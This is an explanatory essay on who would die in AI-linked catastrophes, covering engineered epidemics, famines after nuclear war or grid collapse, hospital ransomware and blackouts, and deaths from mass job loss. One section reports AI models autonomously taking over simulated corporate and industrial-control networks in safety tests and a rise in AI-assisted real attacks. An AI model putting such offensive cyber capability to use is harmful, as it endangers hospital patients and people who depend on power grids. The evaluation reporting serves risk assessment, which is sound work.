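The poorest countries do not seem to have had the highest death rates in the COVID-19 pandemic. According to PAHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic*, high-income countries had 15% of the excess deaths in the first two years, middle-income countries 81% and low-income countries 4%. The high-income share is close to those countries' share of the world's population, about 16%, while the low-income share is less than half of theirs, about 9%. Peru had the largest proportional rise, with deaths 97% above the expected number.

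Both parts of this result call for some caution. Only 6 of the 47 countries in the WHO's Africa region had monthly death records for the period, so the low figure for the poorest countries comes largely from a statistical model. *Global Excess Mortality during COVID-19 Pandemic*, which pools results from 79 countries, reports an excess death rate in middle-income countries nearly twice that in high-income ones.

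Poor countries' young populations did much to protect them from COVID-19. *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates* (Rickards and Kilpatrick, 2023) estimates that in New York in early 2020, the virus killed 0.06% of infected people aged 18 to 45 and 4.7% of those over 75. *Predicted COVID-19 fatality rates based on age, sex, comorbidities* (Ghisolfi, Almås and colleagues, 2020) uses the age, sex and existing illnesses of each region's population to predict what share of infected people would die. The predictions ranged from 0.11% in western sub-Saharan Africa to 1.07% in the rich countries of Asia and the Pacific. The true figure for Africa was probably higher, because the predictions assume that everyone can get the hospital care available in a rich country.

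Within a country, where people of the same age are easier to compare, disadvantaged people again died at higher rates. *Occupation and Educational Attainment Characteristics Associated With COVID-19 Mortality* covers Californians aged 18 to 65 up to February 2021. People with no more than a high school education made up 37% of this population and 69% of the deaths, so their risk was nearly four times everyone else's. People whose jobs allowed remote work were about 40% as likely to die as the rest. The death rate was 139 per 100,000 for Latino men and 15 per 100,000 for white women. These comparisons are unadjusted, so differences in age or health may explain some of the gap.

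The timing suggests that work was a large part of the cause. Excess deaths among Latino Californians rose from 16 per million during the shutdown of March and April 2020 to 51 per million during the reopening that followed, according to *Excess Mortality in California During the Coronavirus Disease 2019 Pandemic*. Age and chronic illness could not have changed much in a few weeks, but many people had gone back to work.

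Vaccines then went to rich countries first. Health workers gave more than 700 million doses in roughly the first four months. According to *The Race for Global Equitable Access to COVID-19 Vaccines*, 87% of them went to high-income and upper-middle-income countries and 0.2% to low-income countries. About one person in four in rich countries had received a vaccine, compared with fewer than one in 500 in poor ones. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, missed its target of covering 20% of each country's population by the end of 2021.

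The order of delivery mattered because most of the deaths came after vaccination began. Msemburi and colleagues estimate that 70% of the excess deaths of 2020 and 2021 occurred in the second year. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimate that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year. *Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* models twenty poorer countries in the early months of vaccination. In the model, these countries would have avoided more than half of their deaths if they had vaccinated as fast as rich ones. Getting the same number of doses earlier would have avoided between 6% and 50%, depending on when each country's wave of infections arrived.

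### An engineered epidemic

AI could make a deliberate epidemic more likely by helping non-experts make a pathogen. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models after their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than a hundred experts wrote with the backing of some thirty governments. Anthropic and OpenAI described their safeguards as precautions.

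Direct evidence from laboratories is weaker. In summer 2025, the research organisation Active Site asked 153 novices to do basic laboratory tasks, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5% of those with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 7% of those with only the internet. The models therefore gave no measurable advantage on the full sequence, although their users did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Models have become much more capable since then, so the trial is a poor guide to what they can do now.

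Who would die in an epidemic depends mainly on which age groups the disease kills, how fast it spreads and how long it takes to produce a vaccine or treatment.

Suppose everyone in two countries is exposed to a new disease. People over 65 make up 20% of the rich country and 4% of the poor one, and worse treatment doubles the chance of death in the poor country. With good treatment, one version of the disease kills 5% of people over 65 and 0.1% of everyone else, and the other kills 1% at every age. The table gives the share of each population that dies, with and without a vaccine that fully protects half of the rich country in time.

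| | Rich country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|
| Kills mainly the old, no vaccine | 1.08% | 0.59% |
| Kills mainly the old, vaccine for half the rich country | 0.54% | 0.59% |
| Kills all ages equally, no vaccine | 1% | 2% |
| Kills all ages equally, vaccine for half the rich country | 0.5% | 2% |

The rich country does worse than the poor one only when the disease mainly kills the old and no vaccine arrives in time. A disease like the 1918 influenza, which killed young adults, would be even worse for the poor country, since young adults make up more of its population.

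The vaccine rows apply only if the disease spreads slowly enough for a vaccine to arrive in time. Most American deaths in the 1918 epidemic occurred between September and December. If an engineered disease spread that fast, even a vaccine developed in half the time of the COVID-19 vaccines would come too late for most people, and the order of delivery would hardly matter. Rich countries would still have better hospitals, but these might fill within weeks. A slower disease would give rich countries time to close their borders, buy the first doses and let office workers stay at home. In that case the deaths would probably fall on poor countries and on manual workers everywhere.

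Geography could make either prediction wrong. The pooled COVID-19 figures show fewer deaths than normal in Oceania, where island states closed their borders early. A deliberate release could also begin in a rich capital, where residents would have the least warning. Very high lethality would weaken all of these advantages, as it did in the Black Death. If an epidemic killed half of humanity, wealthy people would probably still survive at a higher rate, but many of them would die.

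AI might also speed up vaccine design. This would save lives overall but could widen the gap between countries unless they agree to share doses.

### Women and men in epidemics and famines

Women do better in epidemics and famines than they did in the shipwrecks. In *Women live longer than men even during severe famines and epidemics*, Zarulli, Barthold Jones and colleagues (2018) studied seven populations in which life expectancy for at least one sex was 20 years or less. The populations included enslaved people in Trinidad, freed American slaves who moved to Liberia, famine victims in Sweden, Ireland and Ukraine, and Icelanders during two measles epidemics. Women had lower death rates at almost all ages and lived longer on average in every population except one of the slave populations.

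Duke Today's *Women Survive Crises Better Than Men* (2018) reports that women's advantage in life expectancy ranged from six months to almost four years. In the Ukrainian famine of 1933, life expectancy at birth was 10.85 years for girls and 7.3 for boys. Most of the difference came from deaths in infancy. Since parents treat baby boys and girls fairly similarly, or favour boys, Zarulli and colleagues infer that the cause is at least partly biological.

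This seems to conflict with Neumayer and Plümper's finding that disasters shorten women's lives more than men's, but the two studies measure different things. If women normally live four years longer than men and a famine cuts the gap to one year, women have lost more years of life than men but still outlive them. Zarulli and colleagues' result therefore does not establish that famines or epidemics hurt men more. It does suggest that an engineered epidemic is unlikely to repeat the pattern of the 2004 tsunami, in which many more women than men died. Men also had higher excess mortality from COVID-19.

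### Why people starve

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that people starve when they lose the means to obtain food, which can happen even where food is plentiful. He called these means "entitlements". People can eat what they grow, what they can buy with their wages or savings, and what the state or other people give them. If the price of rice quadruples and wages stay the same, a labourer who could buy two kilograms a day can buy only half a kilogram, however much rice the merchants have.

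Sen's main example was the Bengal famine of 1943, which he estimated killed about three million people. By his figures, the food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Wartime spending had pushed up the price of rice, while farm labourers' wages lagged far behind. Labourers, fishermen and craftsmen starved in the countryside, while many residents of Calcutta got subsidised rations.

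The economist Peter Bowbrick and other critics reply that the harvest figures were unreliable and the real shortage was much larger. If they are right, Sen was mistaken about why food became expensive in Bengal. But the famine would still have killed the people who could not pay for food, and that is the part of his theory most relevant to who dies.

Sen also argued that famines do not occur in working democracies. A government that faces elections and a free press has strong reasons to act before people starve, and preventing a famine is usually cheap, since public jobs or cash can enable people to buy food again. India has had no famine on the scale of Bengal's since independence, while China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions.

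The political scientist Olivier Rubin and others dispute the claim that democracies do not have famines, because people starved under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Defenders can answer that these were weak democracies or that the deaths were too few to count as a famine, but with enough such exceptions the claim becomes true by definition. The objection does not refute a weaker claim, that democracy makes large famines much less likely. Democracy also protects only a government's own voters. In 2007 and 2008, India restricted rice exports to keep prices down at home, which raised prices for importing countries.

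### Food after a war or a loss of infrastructure

An AI failure could cut the food supply by contributing to a nuclear war or by disabling the power grids that factories and pumps depend on. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Xia, Robock and colleagues modelled how soot from cities burning in a nuclear war would block sunlight and cool the planet, then used crop and fishery models to calculate the calories left in each country. They estimate that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. Most of the deaths would be among people living far from any explosion.

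Harvests would fall most in the middle and high latitudes, which contain many rich countries and major grain exporters. Australia and New Zealand would do comparatively well. In the model, international food trade stops, so wealth would do little to help a country that could not grow enough food. In a smaller war, trade might partly continue, and rich importers could outbid poor ones for the remaining food.

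*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf et al., 2024) estimates how much yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat would fall if a global loss of electrical infrastructure cut off supplies of fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. The losses would be 15% to 37% in the first year, depending on the crop, and 35% to 48% once stocks ran out. Parts of Europe and the Americas could lose up to 75%, while most African countries would lose much less because their farmers use fewer of these inputs.

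This looks like a reversal of the usual pattern, and it gives some support to Osterholm's remark about subsistence farmers. But a larger fall in yields would not necessarily mean more deaths. Rich countries feed much of their grain to animals and could eat it themselves, whereas a poor country that imports its wheat could starve even if its own harvest were unaffected. Neither model addresses who would get the remaining food, which Sen thought was the decisive question. Xia and colleagues calculate only how many people the remaining calories could feed. Where markets still worked, the food would go to people with savings or valuable work. If money stopped working too, farmers and whoever controlled the grain stores would have the advantage, and poor city dwellers would probably be among the first to starve.

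## Failures of electricity, hospitals and other essential services

A long power cut starts to kill people well before food runs short, and the first to die are mostly people who were already ill. A home ventilator's battery may last only a few hours. Most dialysis patients need treatment about three times a week, and clinics cannot provide it without electricity and clean water. Hospitals have diesel generators, but these need fuel deliveries, and the pumps that fill the lorries often run on mains power. The number of deaths therefore depends heavily on whether the outage outlasts the backup power.

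A cyberattack can do similar harm without cutting the power. According to the news site SecureWorld (2024), when a hospital loses its computers, staff may not know which medicines a patient takes or is allergic to. They have to carry lab results by hand, cannot monitor patients remotely, and send ambulances to hospitals farther away.

### Ransomware attacks on hospitals

The best evidence on deaths from cyberattacks comes from studies of ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's computers until it pays. *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked attacks on US hospitals to claims data from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. An earlier working paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. Patient numbers fell by 17% to 25% in the first week and recovered within about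 three weeks.

Hospitals under attack turn some patients away, so those they admit during an attack may differ from their usual patients. The researchers therefore focused on patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. These patients were sicker than average because anyone who recovered quickly had already gone home, so a simple comparison with earlier patients would exaggerate the harm. Instead, they compared the gap between these two groups at attacked hospitals with the same gap at hospitals elsewhere in the state.

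Attacks on hospitals raised the in-hospital death rate, which averaged 3.74%, by 1.27 percentage points, or about one extra death for every 80 patients, according to the appendix to Neprash and colleagues' paper. The increase was 1.40 points when the comparison group was hospitals that criminals attacked later.

The size of the effect is less certain than these figures suggest. The working paper's main estimate was only 0.77 points and marginally significant, so the estimate depends a good deal on the choice of comparison hospitals. The paper also found no rise in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital. The attacks may mostly have brought forward deaths that would have happened within weeks anyway, or this wider measure may have been too noisy to show the effect.

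Black patients seem to have fared worse. In the working paper, their in-hospital death rate rose by 2.20 to 2.27 percentage points, compared with 0.77 to 1.2 points for all patients. McGlave and colleagues link this to other research finding that overstretched hospitals harmed Black patients more than white patients. Black patients may also have been in the hospitals hit by the worst attacks. Attacks that delayed care or diverted ambulances raised the death rate by 1.28 to 1.87 points. The estimate for Black patients comes from a smaller group and does not appear in the published appendix.

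The total number of deaths is small. An earlier version of the study put it at 42 to 67 Medicare patients over six years, according to Paubox, which sells secure email to health-care organisations. That estimate leaves out most younger patients and anyone who died because an ambulance had farther to go.

It is unclear whether a cyberattack on one hospital also harms patients at nearby hospitals. Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths among inpatients at nearby hospitals. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review, cites a study of patients taken to hospitals near an attacked one after their hearts stopped outside hospital. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% during the attack. One survivor among 22 patients would give a rate of 4.5%, so the numbers may be very small. The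 two results could both be right, because cardiac arrest patients need immediate treatment, while most inpatients can wait an extra hour for a scan.

*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found that the 2017 ransomware attack cut admissions at infected hospitals in England by about 6% a day. It did not find an increase in deaths in emergency departments. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* reports that affected hospitals scored about 7 points higher on a mortality index for the whole year. The attack lasted about a week, so it is unlikely to explain this difference. Hospitals with old computers may have had other problems too.

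### Blackouts in Puerto Rico, Texas and New York

Hurricane Maria cut off power to nearly all of Puerto Rico in September 2017, and some places had none for most of a year. The government at first counted 64 deaths. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* found 1,650 more death certificates in roughly the six months after the storm than in the same months a year earlier, an increase of about 10%. The 10% figure understates the rise in the death rate, because many people had left the island. Researchers at George Washington University adjusted for the departures and estimated 2,975 excess deaths by the end of February 2018.

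They also found that the risk of death rose by about 45% in the least economically developed municipalities and by about 35% among men aged 65 and over. The risk was still high in both groups when the study ended. The 45% figure compares municipalities, not individuals.

The death certificates show that 76.5% of those who died after the storm were 65 or older, about the same share as before. Death rates therefore rose by roughly similar proportions among old and young, so there were far more extra deaths per thousand among the old.

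Deaths from heart disease, diabetes, sepsis and Alzheimer's disease all increased after Hurricane Maria, as one would expect if people could not get regular care. Kishore and colleagues (2018) surveyed 3,299 households and found that the average household went 84 days without electricity between the storm and the end of the year. They attributed about a third of deaths after the storm to delayed or interrupted care. But Maria also wrecked homes, roads and water systems, so nobody can say how many people would have died from the loss of power alone.

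The Texas power failure of February 2021 did much less physical damage. Extreme cold froze equipment at gas wells and power stations as demand for heating rose sharply. Grid operators cut off more than four million homes and businesses to save the rest of the grid. Some of these cuts disabled equipment that supplied gas to power stations, which made the shortage worse. The state health department counted 246 deaths. About two-thirds were from cold, and 19 were from carbon monoxide, which can build up when people run generators or burn charcoal indoors. BuzzFeed News used excess mortality to estimate about 700 deaths in the worst week, with a range of 426 to 978.

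Using satellite images, Carvallo and colleagues (2021) found that Texas neighbourhoods with a high share of minority residents were about four times as likely to lose power as mostly white ones, while income made little difference. Utilities tried to spare the lines that served hospitals and other critical sites, so households on those lines kept their power too. Money presumably mattered more once the power was off, since richer people could more easily move to a hotel or heat a well-insulated house.

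A software bug contributed to the blackout of August 2003. It silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room, and a local problem grew until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no power. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimate that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City, a 28% rise in deaths, although most of the city had power again within about a day. At the same daily rate per person, a three-week blackout affecting thirty million people would kill several thousand. The toll would probably be higher, because most backup power supplies would fail after the first few days.

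### What AI had changed by December 2026

In tests, AI models can now break into well-secured networks without human help. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, the best model completed a much easier simulation in three of ten attempts.

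The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The target was also a company network rather than a power grid. To cause a blackout, attackers usually have to get from office computers into the separate systems that control switches and turbines. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts.

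Real attacks are increasing too. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use AI agents to find and exploit familiar weaknesses faster and more cheaply, and the NCSC thinks good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks. In Japan, companies and institutions reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal data in the first half of October, compared with 303 in all of September and 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year (Xinhua, 2026, *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April*). *Double Trouble* (2026) attributes many of the attacks in Japan to AI tools, but the counts do not separate AI-assisted attacks from others.

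On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026). An earlier FBI alert, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), describes ARTEX, an AI hacking tool that people with little technical skill can use. Attackers have used it against energy and health-care organisations, among others, and some have gone from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours.

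These reports mostly describe break-ins and stolen data. None attributes a death or a long power outage to an AI-assisted attack, and the deaths in the ransomware study occurred before AI agents could do this kind of work. Attackers have clearly become more able to cause a deadly outage, but it is less clear how many want to. A criminal group can profit from stolen data without killing anyone, whereas a state at war might cut off an enemy's power on purpose.

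### Who would lose most

Rich, highly connected societies are more exposed to cyberattacks, and US hospitals show some sign of the same pattern. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* reports that attacked hospitals had average revenue of $361 million, compared with $222 million for the others. Criminals may prefer victims who can pay. But an attack on a rural hospital may do more harm, because its patients are often older, sicker and already short of care (McDill, 2024, *Rural hospitals may be more vulnerable to ransomware attacks*). The next hospital may also be an hour's drive away.

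Low connectivity gives some protection, since a village without mains electricity has no supply for hackers to cut. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers went to the substations and restored it by hand within hours. A more automated grid might have taken longer to recover.

Poor people often depend on connected systems that they do not use directly. In June 2024, ransomware disrupted South Africa's National Health Laboratory Service, which runs tests for the public hospitals and clinics that serve about 80% of the population. Patients with private insurance mostly use other laboratories. People with no electricity at home may still need a clinic's refrigerator, mobile payments or imported grain. A long infrastructure failure could also threaten the food supply.

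Power cuts seem to be dangerous even where people are used to them. In a study of health facilities in Ghana, Apenteng and colleagues (2018) found that the risk of death in a facility was 43% higher for each day on which the power was off for more than two hours. The true effect is probably smaller, because facilities with unreliable power are likely to have other problems.

Suppose an attack disrupts essential services for 60% of people in a rich country and 15% in a poor one. The poor country has the higher death rate only if the people affected there are more than four times as likely to die as those affected in the rich country. For natural hazards, Peduzzi and colleagues' figures imply that the least developed countries are about forty times as vulnerable as the most developed. The gap for outages is probably much smaller, since rich countries have more old people and more patients who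 depend on machines.

A short attack on a rich country's essential services would mainly kill old and sick people there. If services failed in many countries for weeks, death rates would probably be higher in poor ones, where hospitals have less fuel in reserve and governments would struggle to outbid others for engineers and spare parts.

AI can also help defenders, but poor organisations may benefit less. Model prices are probably not the main obstacle. Models that anyone can download are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber skills, and much cheaper to run, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A small hospital could use one to look for weaknesses in its network, although attackers could use the same model.

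Fixing the weaknesses is harder. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports an NCSC official's argument that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A hospital, for example, cannot let an AI agent experiment on equipment that keeps patients alive. Even free software updates only help once someone installs them. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry two months before the attack, but many English hospitals had not installed it.

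Rich organisations will probably have better access to AI defences, mainly because they have more security staff and newer equipment, though there is little direct evidence on this yet. Shared services could narrow the gap, because a cloud company that secures its systems protects a village clinic as well as a bank. But if the company fails, both lose service at once.

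## Loss of work and income

Job loss causes deaths more slowly than loss of electricity does. In the main American study, one or two extra deaths occurred each year for every 1,000 men who lost their jobs, and the extra deaths continued for about twenty years. Hundreds of millions of people could lose work because of AI, so even a small rise in each person's yearly risk of dying could mean many deaths.

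Job loss can damage health. People with less money may eat worse, put off treatment or move to poorer housing. Many Americans also lose the health insurance that came with the job. Prolonged stress contributes to heart disease, and some people start to drink heavily or take drugs. Stevens, an economist at the University of California, Davis, notes that job loss also makes divorce more likely and harms the health and education of the workers' children. When a large employer closes, people who never worked there suffer too, because local shops lose customers and local governments lose tax revenue.

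### Deaths after mass layoffs

Unemployed people die at higher rates than people with jobs, partly because sick people are more likely to lose their jobs. Researchers therefore study mass layoffs and plant closures, in which healthy and sick workers lose their jobs together.

*Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) followed about 21,600 men in Pennsylvania who had worked for the same employer from 1974 to 1979. A third of them left between 1980 and 1986 as their employers shrank by at least 30%. In the year after losing their jobs, these men died at a rate 50% to 100% higher than expected. Twenty years later, the rate was still 10% to 15% higher. If the higher death rate lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier on average.

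Between 1987 and 1993, 5.2 per 1,000 of the men who had lost their jobs died each year, compared with 3.7 per 1,000 of the others. Between 2000 and 2006, the rates were 11.9 and 10.3. The relative risk fell from 1.4 to 1.2 because death rates rise with age, which makes the later harm look smaller than it was. The absolute gap stayed at around 1.5 deaths per 1,000 men each year.

Employers might have laid off their least healthy workers first. To test this, Sullivan and von Wachter compared everyone at the shrinking firms, including the men who kept their jobs, with everyone at stable firms. The results were consistent with the main estimate, which is good evidence that the layoffs caused the deaths. The size of the effect may not be the same elsewhere. The study left out women, because too few had such stable jobs at the time, and Pennsylvania was in a severe recession in which its steel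 industry was collapsing.

Lost earnings seem to explain much of the long-run rise in deaths. The men's earnings fell by about 40% at first and were still about 15% lower after eleven years. Sullivan and von Wachter calculate that lower earnings could account for half to three-quarters of that rise, and less steady earnings for about another fifth. They do not claim to have proved this, since other factors such as depression could reduce a man's earnings and also shorten his life. They also had no data on health insurance. Men who lost their jobs close to retirement had little or no long-run increase in deaths, perhaps because they soon qualified for pensions and Medicare.

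Job loss has also raised deaths in countries with strong welfare systems, though perhaps not for as long. *Does Job Loss Shorten Life?* (Eliason and Storrie, 2009) studied Swedish workplaces that closed in the late 1980s. The death rate of men who lost their jobs was 44% higher in the first four years and no higher after that, while women's overall death rate did not rise. Suicides and alcohol-related deaths roughly doubled for both sexes. Sullivan and von Wachter also cite a Norwegian study that found a somewhat higher risk of death after plants downsized, and a Finnish one that found no increase.

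The increase in mortality in Sweden is close to the low end of the early increase in Pennsylvania, so generous benefits do not seem to have prevented the early deaths. Benefits may have prevented later deaths, since European workers usually lose less income and keep their health cover. But the economies and the workers differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence that welfare systems explain the difference.

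*Are some populations resilient to recessions?* covers Finns aged 25 to 64 between 1989 and 2007. By a rough calculation from its counts, people who had lost a job died of alcohol-related causes at about five times the rate of people in stable employment, and by suicide at two to three times the rate, but were no more likely to die of cancer. These figures do not adjust for age, and heavy drinkers are more likely to lose their jobs, so the true effect of job loss is probably smaller.

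Unemployment also does harm that money would not repair. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review from Google DeepMind, reports that unemployed people can become happier on reaching retirement age, even if their income and daily routine stay the same. Part of the harm therefore seems to come from being out of work when others expect one to work. This part might shrink if nearly everyone lost their job to AI, but probably not if some people lost theirs while their neighbours kept working.

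### Robots and the decline of communities

Industrial robots are the closest precedent for AI job losses that researchers have linked to deaths. *Death by Robots?* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022) covers the United States between 1993 and 2007. Places gained robots at different rates largely because they started with different industries, which makes it possible to separate the effect of robots from other local changes. Each additional robot per 1,000 workers led to about eight more deaths per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54 and four more per 100,000 women of that age, according to Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The causes included drug overdoses, suicide, homicide and heart disease.

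Lost jobs alone can't easily explain eight deaths. *You have been terminated* cites an estimate by Acemoglu and Restrepo that one more robot per 1,000 workers lowers the employed share of the population by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points, or 180 to 340 jobs per 100,000 people. In Sullivan and von Wachter's data, about 370 of every 100,000 middle-aged men who had kept their jobs died each year. If job loss doubled that risk, 340 lost jobs would cause only one or two extra deaths a year. Robots probably took more jobs from middle-aged men than from other people, but hardly the six times as many needed to explain eight deaths.

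So either the estimate is too high or most of the extra deaths were among people who had not lost a job to a robot. The second explanation is plausible, because robots also lowered wages and made it harder for everyone in the area to find work. Research on car factories supports it. *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality* compared whole counties near plants that closed between 1999 and 2016 with counties near plants that stayed open. Penn LDI reports that overdose deaths among white men aged 18 to 65 rose substantially after closures.

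Robots had less effect on middle-aged men's deaths from suicide and overdose in US states with more generous unemployment insurance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. These states differ in other ways too, which may explain part of the result. How the effects differ between men and women may also vary by country. *Industrial robots and worker health in China* found that robot adoption was associated with worse health for men on an objective measure and better health for women.

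Many accounts of these deaths rely on the idea of "deaths of despair", the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton's term for deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide. Such deaths rose sharply among less educated white Americans after 1999, and Case and Deaton attribute much of the rise to the long decline of working-class life. Ruhm (2024), in *"Despair" and Death in the United States*, tested whether worsening mental health could explain the rise. He compared changes in each state's death rates with changes in answers to a large telephone survey, which asks people on how many of the past 30 days their mental health was "not good".

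Mental health worsened in every group between 1993 and 2019, and Ruhm estimates that this raised death rates. But worsening mental health was not the main reason deaths rose among white and Black Americans of working age. Suicide, which ought to be the clearest sign of despair, had a much weaker link to poor mental health than drug deaths did. Deaths from heart and lung disease also rose as mental health got worse. In earlier work, Ruhm gave more weight to the spread of dangerous drugs than to economic decline.

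Ruhm's results weaken the claim that despair was the main cause, but they do not conflict with the layoff studies. A man who cannot afford his heart medicine after a layoff may die without ever reporting depression in a survey. Ruhm's results do suggest that job losses on the same scale could kill more people in a country where cheap opioids are widely available than in one without them.

### Why a recession can lower the death rate

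Deaths in the United States have often fallen during recessions, the opposite of what one would expect if job loss kills people. *Lives versus Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2025) compared 741 local labour markets, some of which suffered much more than others in the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009. For each percentage point rise in local unemployment, the local death rate fell by 0.5%. Unemployment rose by 4.6 points nationally, which implies a 2.3% fall in the death rate. The effect seems to have lasted at least ten years, though the later estimates are less certain.

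Only 27% of the more than 300 experts whom Finkelstein and colleagues surveyed expected the recession to have lowered the death rate, while half expected it to have raised it. The reduction could reflect people avoiding the worst-hit places, which would have left fewer people there to die. But when the researchers followed older Americans according to where they had lived in 2003, the estimated reduction was still 0.37%, compared with about 0.5% before.

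About three-quarters of the deaths that the recession averted would have been among people aged 65 and over, most of whom had no job to lose. The whole decline in deaths was among people with no more than a high school education. Cleaner air may explain between a fifth and all of the decline.

Job loss can raise deaths among the people who lose work even while a recession lowers deaths overall, as a rough calculation shows. Stevens reports that more than 8 million Americans lost their jobs in the Great Recession. If 4 in every 1,000 of them would normally have died within a year, and job loss raised that risk by 50% to 100%, it would have caused 16,000 to 32,000 extra deaths in the first year. About 2.4 million Americans died each year at the time, so a 2.3% fall is about 55,000 fewer deaths. Both findings can be true if the recession prevented roughly 70,000 to 90,000 deaths through cleaner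 air and other benefits. The estimate of extra deaths is probably too high, because most of the 8 million had not held their jobs as long as the men in Pennsylvania.

The two kinds of study are harder to reconcile on suicide. Eliason and Storrie found that suicides rose after Swedish plants closed, but Finkelstein and colleagues found that they fell in the places where unemployment rose most. Perhaps people cope better with a recession they expect to end than with the permanent loss of an industry. Finkelstein and colleagues cite research that found more fatal overdoses in areas that lost jobs to Chinese imports.

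Job losses from AI would probably not bring the main health benefit of a recession, which is cleaner air. Factories and power stations pollute less in a recession because they produce less, but a company that replaces its staff with AI can produce as much as before, and data centres need a lot of electricity. Fewer people would drive to work, but traffic deaths made up only about 7% of the deaths averted in the Great Recession. The American evidence therefore gives little reason to expect mass unemployment from AI to save lives overall.

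AI could also cause an ordinary slump if people without wages stopped spending. *Generative AI may create a socioeconomic tipping point through labour displacement (2025)* simulates this for Australia. In the model, even a moderate shift from labour to AI could double the share of available labour left unused and cut disposable income per head by 26% by 2050. This projection depends heavily on how many new jobs the economy creates and on what the government does. The Great Recession might be the wrong guide to how such a slump would affect health. Finkelstein and colleagues cite a study of nearly three dozen countries over 200 years in which small recessions were associated with lower death rates and large ones with higher death rates.

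### Which jobs AI could take

Economists who study AI often measure "exposure", meaning roughly how much of a worker's time AI could save. "AI exposure" is a clearer name, because "exposure" alone can suggest a hazard, and a worker whose tasks AI speeds up may keep the job and even earn more.

The World Bank estimates that AI could automate 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries and 4.5% in low- and middle-income countries (*AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth*, 2026). The gap is much smaller for another group of jobs, in which AI could make workers more productive. Roy's *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality* (2026) gives the Bank's figures for this group as just over 18% of jobs in advanced economies and just over 16% in developing ones.

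A job in a rich country is about three times as likely to be at risk as one in a poorer country, but most of the jobs at risk are probably in poorer countries. Rich countries have about 16% of the world's people. If they have a similar share of its workers, about 60% of the jobs at risk are in poorer countries.

*The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compares AI exposure in 141 countries. It gives each occupation an exposure score, and a country's score is the average across its workers. Luxembourg, which has a large finance industry, has the highest score at 0.37, and Burundi, where most people farm, has the lowest at 0.14. The share of workers in white-collar jobs accounts for 91% of the variation in scores between countries.

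The scores come from workers' ratings of tasks in Polish occupational data, so a bookkeeper in Burundi gets the same score as one in Luxembourg, even if the bookkeeper in Burundi works on paper. The scores also date from 2025 and probably understate what current models can do. Murugan and colleagues found that countries with higher scores do use AI more, but they stress that the score is not a forecast of job losses and add that current data are too limited to compare AI's effects on employment or wages across countries.

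Women had higher AI exposure than men in 126 of the 138 countries with separate figures, mainly because more of them work in offices and sales. In the Philippines, the scores were 0.30 for women and 0.22 for men. Men had higher exposure in India and Pakistan, where more women work on farms or in household businesses. Deaths might not follow the same pattern, since workplace closures in Sweden raised men's overall death rate but not women's.

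Lower AI exposure may not protect poorer countries for long. A study of 135 countries by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank found that disruption may reach developing countries before higher productivity does, according to Digital Watch's *ILO and World Bank paper says GenAI may deepen labour-market divides*. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn attributes this to unequal internet access. Workers whose jobs AI could automate are often already online, so AI can replace them quickly, while many of the workers AI could help lack a reliable connection.

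### Who has lost work so far

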